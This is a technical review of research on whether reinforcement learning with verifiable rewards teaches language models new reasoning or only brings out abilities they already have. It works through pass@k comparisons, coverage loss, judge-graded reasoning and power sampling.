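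Unless it is due to sampling error, a crossing proves that the success rate fell on at least one problem, because otherwise the trained model's pass@k would be at least as high as the base model's at every k. The rate need not have fallen to zero. If training had cut the success rate on the hard problem from 2% to 0.1%, pass@100 would still drop to 0.55, but with 10,000 attempts the trained model would almost certainly solve both problems.

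An average can also stay the same while the set of solved problems changes. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, a model and its RLVR-trained version each solved 12 of 50 language puzzles, but only 10 were the same. Finding out whether training added or removed solutions requires comparing the results problem by problem.

### Right answers by luck

In mathematics, checkers usually grade only the final answer, so a response can pass by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses uniformly among them will find the right one within 1,024 tries with probability 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%, so it would pass about 19 of 30 problems without reading them. A language model could easily do better, since even a poor understanding of a problem may narrow the answer to a few dozen candidates.

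Guessing can raise both models' scores, but it probably helps the starting model more at large k because its answers vary more. Wu and colleagues drew 32 responses per question from several pairs of models, and in every comparison the trained model's final answers varied less than the starting model's.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked the reasoning by hand. For each model, they took the hardest problems it solved, those it got right in fewer than 5% of attempts, and read every chain of reasoning that reached the right answer. They then counted the problems with at least one valid chain.

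| Problems with at least one valid chain | Starting model | RLVR-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after removing guessable problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

For the AIME, the researchers first asked a base model to answer each problem directly, without reasoning. They dropped a problem as guessable if the model got it right at least once but in under 5% of tries, which left 18 of the 30. The base model solved seven hard problems among these, but the researchers set one aside because the model's reasoning skipped steps.

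These checks are good evidence that base models don't solve hard problems only by guessing, and they give no sign that the trained model guesses less. But the AIME sample is tiny, and the 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 6 runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. The filter also removed the problems on which guessing was most likely, so the count doesn't measure how often the base model guessed on those. The 5% cutoff includes problems that the model got right 50 times in 1,024 samples, whereas lucky answers should matter most for problems it got right once or twice. Still, the two models' pass@k curves followed much the same pattern on the 18 remaining problems as on the full set, so the guessable problems can't be the whole explanation.

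Their other reply was to test the models on programming problems, where a program has to pass every test and a lucky guess is very unlikely. The curves followed the same pattern as in mathematics. This is probably the stronger reply, but it depends on good tests, as *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) warns. HumanEval averages 7.7 tests per problem, and a program can pass them all and still fail on untested inputs.

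### Grading the reasoning as well

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, June 2025) argued that lucky answers had misled researchers about RLVR. It proposed CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts a sample as correct only if both its answer and its written reasoning (chain of thought) are correct.

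There were too many solutions to check by hand, so the researchers had them judged by a language model with 8 billion parameters, distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1. Given a problem and a solution, the model listed any errors in calculation, logic or concepts and any missing steps, then gave a verdict of yes or no. It judged each solution three times. The researchers plotted separate results for accepting a solution if at least one, at least two, or all three verdicts were yes.

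They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model trained from it with RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that contest came out after the base model's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. The other three benchmarks gave less support, because the base model already reasoned correctly within a few tries on MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

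Some of the base model's correct answers are lucky, but a checker that grades only the final answer gives them full credit. For a problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, the model assumed that the rhombus was a square, made further mistakes, and still arrived at the correct answer, 480. For a problem about the area of a heptagon, it added four numbers whose sum is about 522 but wrote 588, which is the correct answer.

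Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers alone should improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound, and that sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. In a large GRPO group, the average reward is 0.26, and the average advantage is about +1.46 for a sound solution and −0.36 for an unsound one. Training therefore shifts the model toward sound reasoning on average. But an unsound solution that happens to reach the right answer gets the same advantage, +1.69, as a sound solution that does. When the researchers repeated the DAPO training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but many of the correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

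The main weakness of CoT-Pass@K is the judge. Wen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems, but they give no error rate. Even a small error rate matters when a model has many attempts. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of flawed solutions and a model reaches the right answer 50 times by flawed reasoning, the judge is 99.5% likely to accept at least one. Requiring three favorable verdicts would reduce this to about 5% if the errors were independent, but a judge that checks the same solution three times will probably repeat some of its mistakes. Such random errors would mostly help the base model, which produces more flawed solutions with right answers, so they can't easily explain the trained model's lead.

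A bias toward the trained model's style could account for some of the difference. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that language models judging programs sometimes accepted incorrect code they had previously rejected, after the researchers lengthened it with meaningless additions. That experiment concerned code, not mathematics, but the trained model in this comparison does write much more, with Wu and colleagues measuring an average of 6,908 tokens per response on AIME 2024 for DAPO-Qwen-32B and 1,247 for its base model. A terse solution is also more likely to leave out a step. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the base model finds the maximum of an expression by trying one well-chosen point, and the judge objects that it never proved that this point gives the maximum. The objection is correct, but the model may have worked out more than it wrote down.

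If the judge is broadly right, training did more than make existing solutions more frequent. On some AIME problems, the base model's 1,024 attempts reached the right answer only by luck, while the trained model's included sound solutions, which counts as creation at that budget. The evidence comes from one pair of models and one judge, and it would be much stronger if mathematicians had graded a random sample of the solutions without knowing which model wrote them.

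### What zero successes prove

A model that fails 128 times on a problem may still have a reasonable chance of solving it. If its true success rate is s, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − s)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of s that makes this probability 5%, which is

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. For n = 128 it is 2.3%. A model with that success rate would get at least one of 16 rollouts right about 31% of the time, so reinforcement learning could find successes to reinforce almost at once. More samples lower the bound slowly. It is 0.29% after 1,024 failures, and Wu and colleagues calculate about 0.037% after 8,192. To get it below one in a million would take about 3 million failures.

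Researchers sometimes pool problems to get a tighter bound. If a model fails all 128 attempts on each of 100 problems, the 12,800 failures put an upper bound of about 0.02% on its average success rate. This bound doesn't tightly limit the success rate on any one problem. The model might have a 2.3% chance on one of them and no chance on the other 99, which would also average about 0.02%.

The pooled bound is also wrong if the researchers chose the problems because the model had failed on them. If a model has a 1% success rate on each of 1,000 problems, it will fail all of its first 128 attempts on about 276 of them. Pooling 100 of these gives an upper bound of 0.02%, although the true rate is 1%. Drawing fresh samples after choosing the problems avoids this error. This matters for experiments that train a model on problems it "cannot" solve, because the model may have failed some of them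 in the first test by chance.

### Choices that move the result

The best temperature depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to succeed. A comparison at one fixed temperature may therefore favor one of the models.

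Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for both the base model and the trained model. They report that the base model got worse above 1.0, while the trained model changed little. Because training had made the trained model's output less varied, they also raised its temperature until its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, matched the base model's. On AMC23 this took a temperature of 0.9. The trained model did slightly better than at 0.6 but still fell behind the base model at large k, so lower variety explains only part of its disadvantage.

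Most of these experiments also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With p = 0.95 and three possible tokens at 90%, 6% and 4%, top-p keeps the first two and discards the third. Sampling software commonly applies temperature first, and a temperature of 0.6 would raise the first token to about 98%, so only that token would be kept. No number of samples would then produce a solution that needs either of the other tokens at that point, even though the softmax gives both a nonzero probability. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues all used p = 0.95. Truncation often helps, because many unlikely tokens are mistakes, but it means that a zero in such an evaluation can depend on the sampling settings as well as the model. A training run that samples at temperature 1 without truncation might find the missing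 solution.

The prompt and answer format matter most for the base model. Researchers often put a few worked examples in a base model's prompt to show it what kind of response they want. Yue and colleagues left these out so that the examples couldn't influence the reasoning, and gave the base and trained models the same prompt, usually the one from RLVR training. Only the trained model had been trained with that prompt, so the base model's high coverage is more impressive, but its failure on a problem is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability to solve it.

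Wu and colleagues ran into the format problem on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. The starting model often gave answers the checker couldn't read, such as a palindrome with spaces between its letters or a fraction in the wrong notation. After training on these puzzles, the model mostly used the expected format. Before comparing the two versions, the researchers rewrote the instructions and made the checker accept more formats so that they wouldn't record correct answers as failures.

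The length limit can favor either model, because a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as a failure. DAPO training made Qwen's responses more than five times as long on AIME 2024, but ProRL, which applied extended RLVR to a distilled Qwen model, cut the average response from 16,363 tokens to 7,786. Wu and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens, but under the 16,384-token limit that Yue and colleagues used, many of the distilled model's attempts would have ended before it answered. The same number of attempts can also require very different amounts of computation. DAPO-Qwen-32B uses as many tokens in 1,024 attempts at these problems as its base model would use in about 5,700.

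The choice of k can reverse the conclusion altogether. On a set of dice-probability puzzles, Wu and colleagues got these results for ProRL and its starting model:

| Attempts per puzzle | Starting model | ProRL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0% | 82% |
| 1,024 | 48% | 100% |
| 8,192 | 100% | 100% |

ProRL seems to have learned something entirely new when measured at 4 attempts, but nothing new at 8,192. With very large numbers of attempts, however, luck becomes a problem again. If the checker accepts one in 10,000 bad responses, a model that can't solve a problem at all still has a 56% chance of being marked correct at least once in 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false acceptances can affect their results at this scale.

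### What a comparison can establish about elicitation

A pass@k comparison is most informative about problems the starting model solves, because one valid solution shows that the model could already solve the problem in k attempts. If the starting model fails every time, the trained model may have gained a new ability, or the researchers may have stopped sampling too soon.

A crossing of the pass@k curves is weaker evidence for elicitation than it appears. It shows that training made some problems harder for the model, but training may also have created solutions to others. If a model loses the ability to solve ten problems and gains the ability to solve five others, its coverage falls, and someone who looks only at the average may conclude that training created nothing.

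Even if the starting model and the trained model solve exactly the same problems, they may use different methods. To count the ways to tile a floor, the starting model may list cases and get the arithmetic right by luck once in 500 tries, while the trained model derives a formula that the starting model would practically never write. Pass@k records a success for both, so by that measure training only elicited the answer. Training may still have created the method, but the only way to find out is to read the responses.

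## Comparisons in which the starting model solves more problems

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning only elicits behavior comes from Yue and colleagues, who gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem before and after RLVR. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the starting models solved more when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR adds no fundamentally new reasoning and that the starting model limits what the trained one can do. Later studies have mostly reproduced the starting models' advantage with many attempts, but they also found problems that only the trained model solved.

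### The crossing curves

Most of the trained models came from other groups. They covered three kinds of task:

| Task | Starting model | Trained version | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models (7B, 14B, 32B), Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo | Six benchmarks, from grade-school problems to the AIME |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-32B | Oat-Zero, DAPO | AIME 2024 |
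| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Code-R1 | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Programming | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepCoder-14B | LiveCodeBench |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Trained by Yue and colleagues | MathVista, MathVision |

The SimpleRL-Zoo models were trained on two sets of mathematics problems and rewarded only for correct answers. On every mathematics benchmark, their base models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts, or roughly 25 problems. Oat-Zero and DAPO are stronger models and began with a lead of nearly 30 points on the AIME, but their base models eventually passed them too. Results for programming and for mathematics with images followed the same pattern.

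The success rates on individual problems explain the averages. On Minerva, training the 7B model increased both the number of problems it solved almost every time and the number it never solved, and reduced the number it solved in 10% or 20% of attempts. So the model learned to reliably solve some problems that it had previously solved only sometimes, and stopped solving others.

Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved. On the AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 of 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model failed four that the starting model had solved and solved one that it hadn't, number 430. That one could easily be luck, but because of it, the trained model's solved problems are only "nearly" a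 subset of the starting model's, as Yue and colleagues say.

### The perplexity test

A model can solve the same problems as before by new methods, so Yue and colleagues tried to find out whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of ln P(token) over all T tokens)

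Yue and colleagues picked two AIME problems at random and drew 16 responses to each from the 7B base model and 16 from its trained version. They measured the perplexity of all the responses under the base model. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and 2 means that it was on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The trained model's responses scored about as low as the base model's most typical responses. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that the base model already contained all the trained model's reasoning paths.

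Two problems are far too few to support such a general claim, and perplexity is also a poor test of it. Perplexity averages over tokens, so a single decisive step barely affects it. For example, if the base model assigns high probability to every token in a 1,000-token solution except one, which has a probability of one in a million, that token multiplies the perplexity by only 1.014 but makes the solution practically unreachable by sampling. The test does show that the trained model writes in a style that is likely under the base model, but it can't show that the base model would have produced the key step.

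### Longer training costs more coverage

To study training itself, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested the model on 821 others from the same collection. They measured coverage with 256 attempts per problem.

| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
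| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by 2 points. On new problems, the same 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The first 150 steps had raised pass@1 on new problems by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point.

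The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues reimplemented six, including GRPO, DAPO and the older PPO, and trained the same model with each. On the new problems, single-attempt accuracy ended between 23.8% and 28.1%, and coverage in 256 attempts between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%. Every trained model's single-attempt accuracy was therefore at least 41 points below the base model's coverage. Yue and colleagues see this gap as a sign that current methods make poor use of what the base model can already do.

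The same experiment provides a small counterexample to the paper's main result. On MATH-500, which none of the runs trained on, all six trained models covered between one and six more of the 500 problems than the base model did. GRPO's figures here come from its step-150 checkpoint, before most of the loss in the table, and the evidence for shrinkage at that stage is weak.

Other runs also lost coverage mainly in the later stages. Wu and colleagues trained a distilled 1.5B model with DAPO for 300 steps. On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 olympiad-level problems, its coverage at 256 attempts fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Relative to the starting model, it had gained 13 problems and lost 22 at step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. On Minerva and AIME 2025, some intermediate checkpoints had slightly higher coverage than the starting model, but the final checkpoint had lower coverage on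 both.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through 7,500 problems. From the fifth pass to the twentieth, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and Minerva rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth pass would have kept most of the gain in pass@1 and avoided this drop in pass@256.

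All these runs are small. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps using about 460,000 responses, less than a tenth of what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. When Yue's group drew 32 responses per problem during training instead of 8, coverage improved slightly but still fell short of the base model's. They left open whether much larger runs would surpass the base model.

### Problems gained and lost

Average coverage does not show whether training gains some problems and loses others, so Wu and colleagues classified each problem separately. A problem is preserved if both models solve it at least once within the same number of attempts, gained if only the trained model does, and lost if only the starting model does. Neither model solves the remaining problems. The team allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts in most of the mathematics comparisons and 1,024 or 2,048 on science, programming, logic and factual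 questions.

| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
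| OVR-7B (mathematics with images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. The same is true of an earlier version of ProRL, which gained 36 problems and lost 163. But problems solved both before and after training far outnumber the gains and the losses. ProRL-1.5B-v2 still solved 93% of the problems its starting model could solve, and nearly all of the 2,436 problems it solved were ones the starting model also solved.

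Some of these changes must be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in several thousand attempts may solve it in one test and not in the next. If training had changed nothing, luck would produce gains and losses about equally often. ProRL's split of 48 gains to 175 losses would then be practically impossible, so ProRL did lose coverage. Luck could easily produce Phi-4's split of 16 to 23, as well as the splits for OLMo and OVR. It could also account for many of ProRL's 48 gains, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell how many are real.

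A large improvement in accuracy can come entirely from problems that both models can solve given enough attempts. One of Wu and colleagues' tests is a hard version of graph coloring, in which the model must color the points of a network so that no two connected points match. ProRL solved 96% of these puzzles on a single attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved all of them. ProRL kept its lead on other tasks. In a version of graph coloring with 20 points, it reached 100% within 8 attempts, while the starting model was at 90% after 4,096 and still rising.

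On puzzles that ask for the total number of legs in a group of animals, ProRL solved 28% on the first attempt and the starting model solved 4%. ProRL reached 30% with two attempts, but its answers had become so consistent that further attempts, up to 1,024, solved no more puzzles. The starting model reached 40% with 1,024 attempts.

Wu and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. For lost problems, ProRL assigned these solutions a lower probability than its starting model did. On AIME 2024, the perplexity of Sonnet's solutions to lost problems rose from 1.70 to 2.12. For gained OlympiadBench problems, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38, though the earlier ProRL version gained only three problems on that benchmark. For AIME problems that neither model solved, it rose from 8.76 to 14.91. Training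 seems to have lowered the probability the model assigns to solutions to the hardest problems.

These counts provide little evidence about pretraining, because none of the starting models was a base model. ProRL began from a 1.5B Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The Skywork and AceReason models started from larger members of the same family, and the other three starting models had also undergone fine-tuning or preference tuning. When ProRL's starting model solves a graph-coloring puzzle, it may be using a method it learned from R1. The comparison can't show whether reinforcement learning could have added the same methods to a base model.

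### Reinforcement learning and imitation on the same problems

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models derived from it: Oat-Zero, trained with RLVR, and DeepSeek's distilled version, trained to imitate R1's solutions. The distilled model solved clearly more problems than the base model at every number of attempts. This is expected if R1 could solve problems that the small model could not. But it also shows that pass@k at large k can detect added ability in a model of this size, so the measure isn't biased against every kind of training.

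The two derived models had learned from different problems, however. Wu and colleagues removed this difference by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single set of about 103,000 problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO. Coverage at 256 attempts was as follows:

| Benchmark | Before training | After fine-tuning | After DAPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
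| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| AMC23 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% |

Fine-tuning never reduced coverage, while DAPO reduced it on four of the six benchmarks. The exceptions were AIME 2024 and 2025, where DAPO solved one and two more problems than the base model, respectively, but each exam has only 30 problems. On single attempts, DAPO usually did better than fine-tuning, for example scoring 85.0% against 78.2% on MATH-500.

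After training with either method, the model solved some problems that the base model hadn't solved in 256 attempts and failed on others that the base model had solved. On OlympiadBench, fine-tuning gained 49 problems and lost 25, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61.

The two methods used the same problems, but fine-tuning had more information because it needs a worked solution to imitate, whereas DAPO needs only the final answer. The comparison shows that this model's coverage could be improved, but not that imitation makes better use of equal information.

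### Why coverage shrinks

Yue and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model both makes RLVR possible and limits it. Pretraining steers the model toward attempts sensible enough to sometimes earn a reward. But attempts that depart far from what the model learned in pretraining are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training keeps returning to familiar solutions. This may explain why coverage doesn't grow, but not why it falls.

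The fall begins with the way on-policy training treats solutions of different frequency. A model samples its common solutions more often, so it reinforces them more often too. Suppose a model answers one problem with a common correct solution 30% of the time, a rare correct solution 2% of the time, and wrong answers the remaining 68%. In the simplest model of this process, each type of response has its own adjustable score, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training follows the average update. The first update raises the common solution's score 15 times as much as the rare one's. The rare solution gains slightly at first and then declines:

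| Overall success rate | Common solution | Rare correct solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32% | 30% | 2.0% |
| 57% | 55% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 94% | 1.0% |
| 99.8% | 99.6% | 0.2% |

The rare solution became ten times rarer even though the checker rewarded it every time it appeared. This is consistent with the loss of variety that Wu and colleagues measured in real models' final answers. ProRL's final answers became less varied (their entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66), even though its wording became more varied (the entropy of its individual token choices rose from 0.44 to 0.52).

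On this one problem, losing the rare solution does no harm, since the model now succeeds almost every time. Coverage falls only if the model needed the rare method for some other problem. The missing link is therefore the effect that training on one problem has on the rest, which is the subject of work by Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. If the model trains on response y to problem x, the effect on response y′ to another problem x′ is approximately

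change in ln P(y′ | x′) ≈ η × K × A

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of y, and K is the dot product of two gradients. Each gradient gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to make one of the two responses more likely. If the directions agree, K is positive, and reinforcing y also helps y′. If they conflict, K is negative and reinforcing y makes y′ less likely. Nguyen and colleagues call this second case negative interference.

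To measure interference, the researchers sampled four responses per training problem from each base model and tracked the probability of the correct ones during GRPO training. The probability fell by more with each update. After about 300 steps, coverage at 256 attempts dropped below the base model's. Across pairs of checkpoints, greater interference was also associated with a greater loss of coverage.

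This measure tracks particular texts that the base model wrote. Those texts become less probable whenever the model changes its style, even if it solves the problem more often. The correlation with lost coverage makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it.

Nguyen and colleagues found better evidence on the Minerva benchmark, where they could see which solution method the model was using less. Qwen2.5-Math models solve problems either by writing Python code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, but code was more accurate on Minerva. During training, the model used code less, and its performance dropped on the Minerva problems it had been solving with code.

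A change in how often a model uses each of two methods can produce crossing curves on its own. Imagine that a model writes code 30% of the time. Three-quarters of the problems yield only to ordinary language and the rest only to code, and the right method works 40% of the time. If training reduces the use of code to 0.5%, the results are:

| | pass@1 | pass@32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code in 30% of attempts | 24% | 99.6% |
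| Code in 0.5% of attempts | 30% | 77% |

In this example, the model is exactly as good at each method as it was before. Only its choice of method has changed, so the apparent loss of ability is a change of propensity. A prompt that asked for Python might let the model solve the lost problems again. Standard pass@k comparisons use one fixed prompt, so they can't distinguish this change from real forgetting.

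The size of the loss on Minerva is also uncertain. For the same untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 256 attempts per problem, Wu and colleagues measured coverage of 63.2%, Nguyen and colleagues 66.9%, and Chen and colleagues 80.9%. Chen and colleagues accepted a response if any of its boxed answers was right, and they report that this rule raised scores, especially on Minerva. The highest and lowest figures differ by almost 18 points, while DAPO training lowered coverage by 8 points in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

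A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't necessarily protect coverage. When Yue and colleagues added a weak one to GRPO, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 became much lower. The usual penalty, KL(q‖p₀), averages over what the trained model writes, so it increases little when the model stops writing a rare type of solution. If training cuts a type of solution from 2% to one in 100,000, the penalty is about 0.02 nats, and it would hardly increase if the solution vanished entirely. The reverse measure, KL(p₀‖q), averages over what the starting model writes. It is 0.13 nats for the same change and grows without limit as the solution disappears. This explains why the usual penalty doesn't protect rare solutions, but not why adding it lowered pass@128.

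Nguyen and colleagues built a training method on these ideas. It skips problems that the model already solves with its single most likely response, and it penalizes the model with the reverse measure. They tested three models, each on four benchmarks, with 256 or 1,024 attempts. Ordinary GRPO had lower coverage than the starting model in 10 of the 12 comparisons, while the new method had higher coverage than the starting model in 9. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, coverage was 67.6% before training, 58.6% after GRPO and 72.0% after the new method. They tested the two changes together, so the results don't show which mattered more.

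Some of GRPO's losses in that experiment are hard to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 48.2% to 25.3% on AIME 2025 at 1,024 attempts, but the model was right on only 0.3% of single attempts. Uniform guessing would score above 48.2% with that many attempts, so the model may mostly have lost variety in its guesses.

### New solutions despite the decline

Chen and colleagues argue that standard RLVR should be expected to reduce coverage whether or not it teaches the model anything new. Their argument starts from the fact that pass@k quickly approaches its maximum as the model's success rate on a problem rises. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. At k = 256, this factor is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. With 8 rollouts per problem, one correct response already suggests a success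 rate of around 1/8. More training on that problem can then barely raise its pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model's responses and may hurt performance on other problems.

In their experiment, the share of updates on problems with 7 or 8 correct rollouts out of 8 rose from 16.0% to 64.3% during training. They call this overtraining.

The argument explains why coverage can fall, but it accounts only for the direct effect of training on a problem the model already solves. Training on solvable problems can also teach the model something that helps with unsolved ones. Overall pass@256 might therefore rise even if every update came from problems where pass@256 was already at its maximum.

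To look for real gains, Chen and colleagues took the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts and retested the model on them after each pass through the training data. The model's initial coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once, implies about 211 such problems out of 977 across OlympiadBench, Minerva and AIME 2025. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, mostly early in training, but the number of problems the model could no longer solve kept growing and soon exceeded the gains. By the end of the basic version of the training, coverage had fallen from 78.5% to 68.7% on OlympiadBench and from 80.9% to 72.4% on Minerva, a net loss of about 89 problems across the two benchmarks.

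As with Wu and colleagues' counts, luck can make a problem appear to become solvable. Chen and colleagues calculated how likely this is when a model has no successes in 256 attempts before training and c successes in 256 afterward. If the model's true success rate didn't change, each success was equally likely to fall in either set of attempts, so the probability that all c fell in the second set is roughly 1 in 2^c. This probability is 50% for one success, so a single success could easily be luck. It is 3.1% for five successes and 0.7% for seven.

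Selecting problems with no successes in the first test adds to the uncertainty, because a large benchmark will probably include some that the model failed by chance. But this effect is small for problems with several successes in the second test. Of 100 problems with a constant success rate of 1%, about eight would show no successes in the first test, and only about one of those would show five or more in the second. Many successes after training are therefore good evidence that the success rate rose, but they don't prove that the starting model couldn't solve the problem, since a model with a true success rate of about 1% could still fail all 256 attempts.

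In another experiment, Chen and colleagues controlled which problems the model learned from. The model attempted every problem 8 times as usual, but they updated it only on problems with a chosen number of correct responses. When they used only problems with no correct responses, coverage at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on both of the harder benchmarks they tested. Training on problems with more correct responses could reduce coverage, and the reductions grew with the success rate.

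In the zero-success version, the researchers removed each problem from the update as soon as the model solved it, so the model was never rewarded for a correct answer and every update made some wrong response less likely. GRPO provides no learning signal from groups with no correct response, so they used a rule that gives wrong answers a negative value even when the whole group fails. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, lowering its probability raises the probability of the alternatives, some of which may be correct. This could raise coverage by making the model's answers more varied, without teaching it any new method.

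The selected problems were also easier than they sound. If a model has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it will fail all of its first 8 attempts about 87% of the time. The training set therefore included many problems that the base model could already solve with enough attempts, so the experiment is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning created new solutions. It is stronger evidence about the cause of shrinkage, because changing which problems the model learned from was enough to reverse it.

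The method that Chen and colleagues recommend gives the most weight to problems with no successes and none to problems solved in at least half the rollouts. It raised pass@1 by between 2.5 and 12.7 points on four benchmarks, and coverage at 256 attempts matched or exceeded the base model's on all four. On three benchmarks, coverage differed by at most 0.4 points. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved 19 problems and the base model solved 16. They ran each method only once, on a single 7B model, so the AIME gain may not appear in another run. But the results on the larger benchmarks show that reinforcement learning can make a model much more accurate without reducing its coverage.

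## Gains without informative rewards, and what changes inside the model

A model that improves without learning which answers are correct probably had the ability already. Researchers have looked for such improvements by changing how they sample from models that have had no reinforcement learning, and by training models on random or wrong rewards. Others have searched the internal activations of trained models for anything the starting model lacked.

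### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, began with the idea that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, making likely responses likelier and unlikely ones rarer. If so, one could define a sharpened distribution and sample from it without training. They raised the probability of each whole response to a power α and rescaled the results to add up to 1:

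p_α(y) = p(y)^α / (the sum of p(y′)^α over all responses y′)

With α = 4, the value they mostly used, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but one token at a time, which gives a different result. Suppose a solution can begin with step A or step B. One solution begins with A and has a probability of 40%, while three begin with B and have a probability of 20% each. A temperature of 0.5 squares the total probabilities of the first steps, 0.4 and 0.6, to give 0.16 and 0.36, so B has a 69% chance of being sampled. Power sampling with α = 2 squares the probability of each complete solution before adding, which gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, making A more likely.

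| | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Power sampling, α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The solution that begins with A | 40% | 31% | 57% |
| Each solution that begins with B | 20% | 23% | 14% |

The lower temperature made the most probable solution less likely. Karan and Du think this matters for reasoning because a tempting early step may have many continuations, none very probable, while a less obvious step leads to a very probable one.

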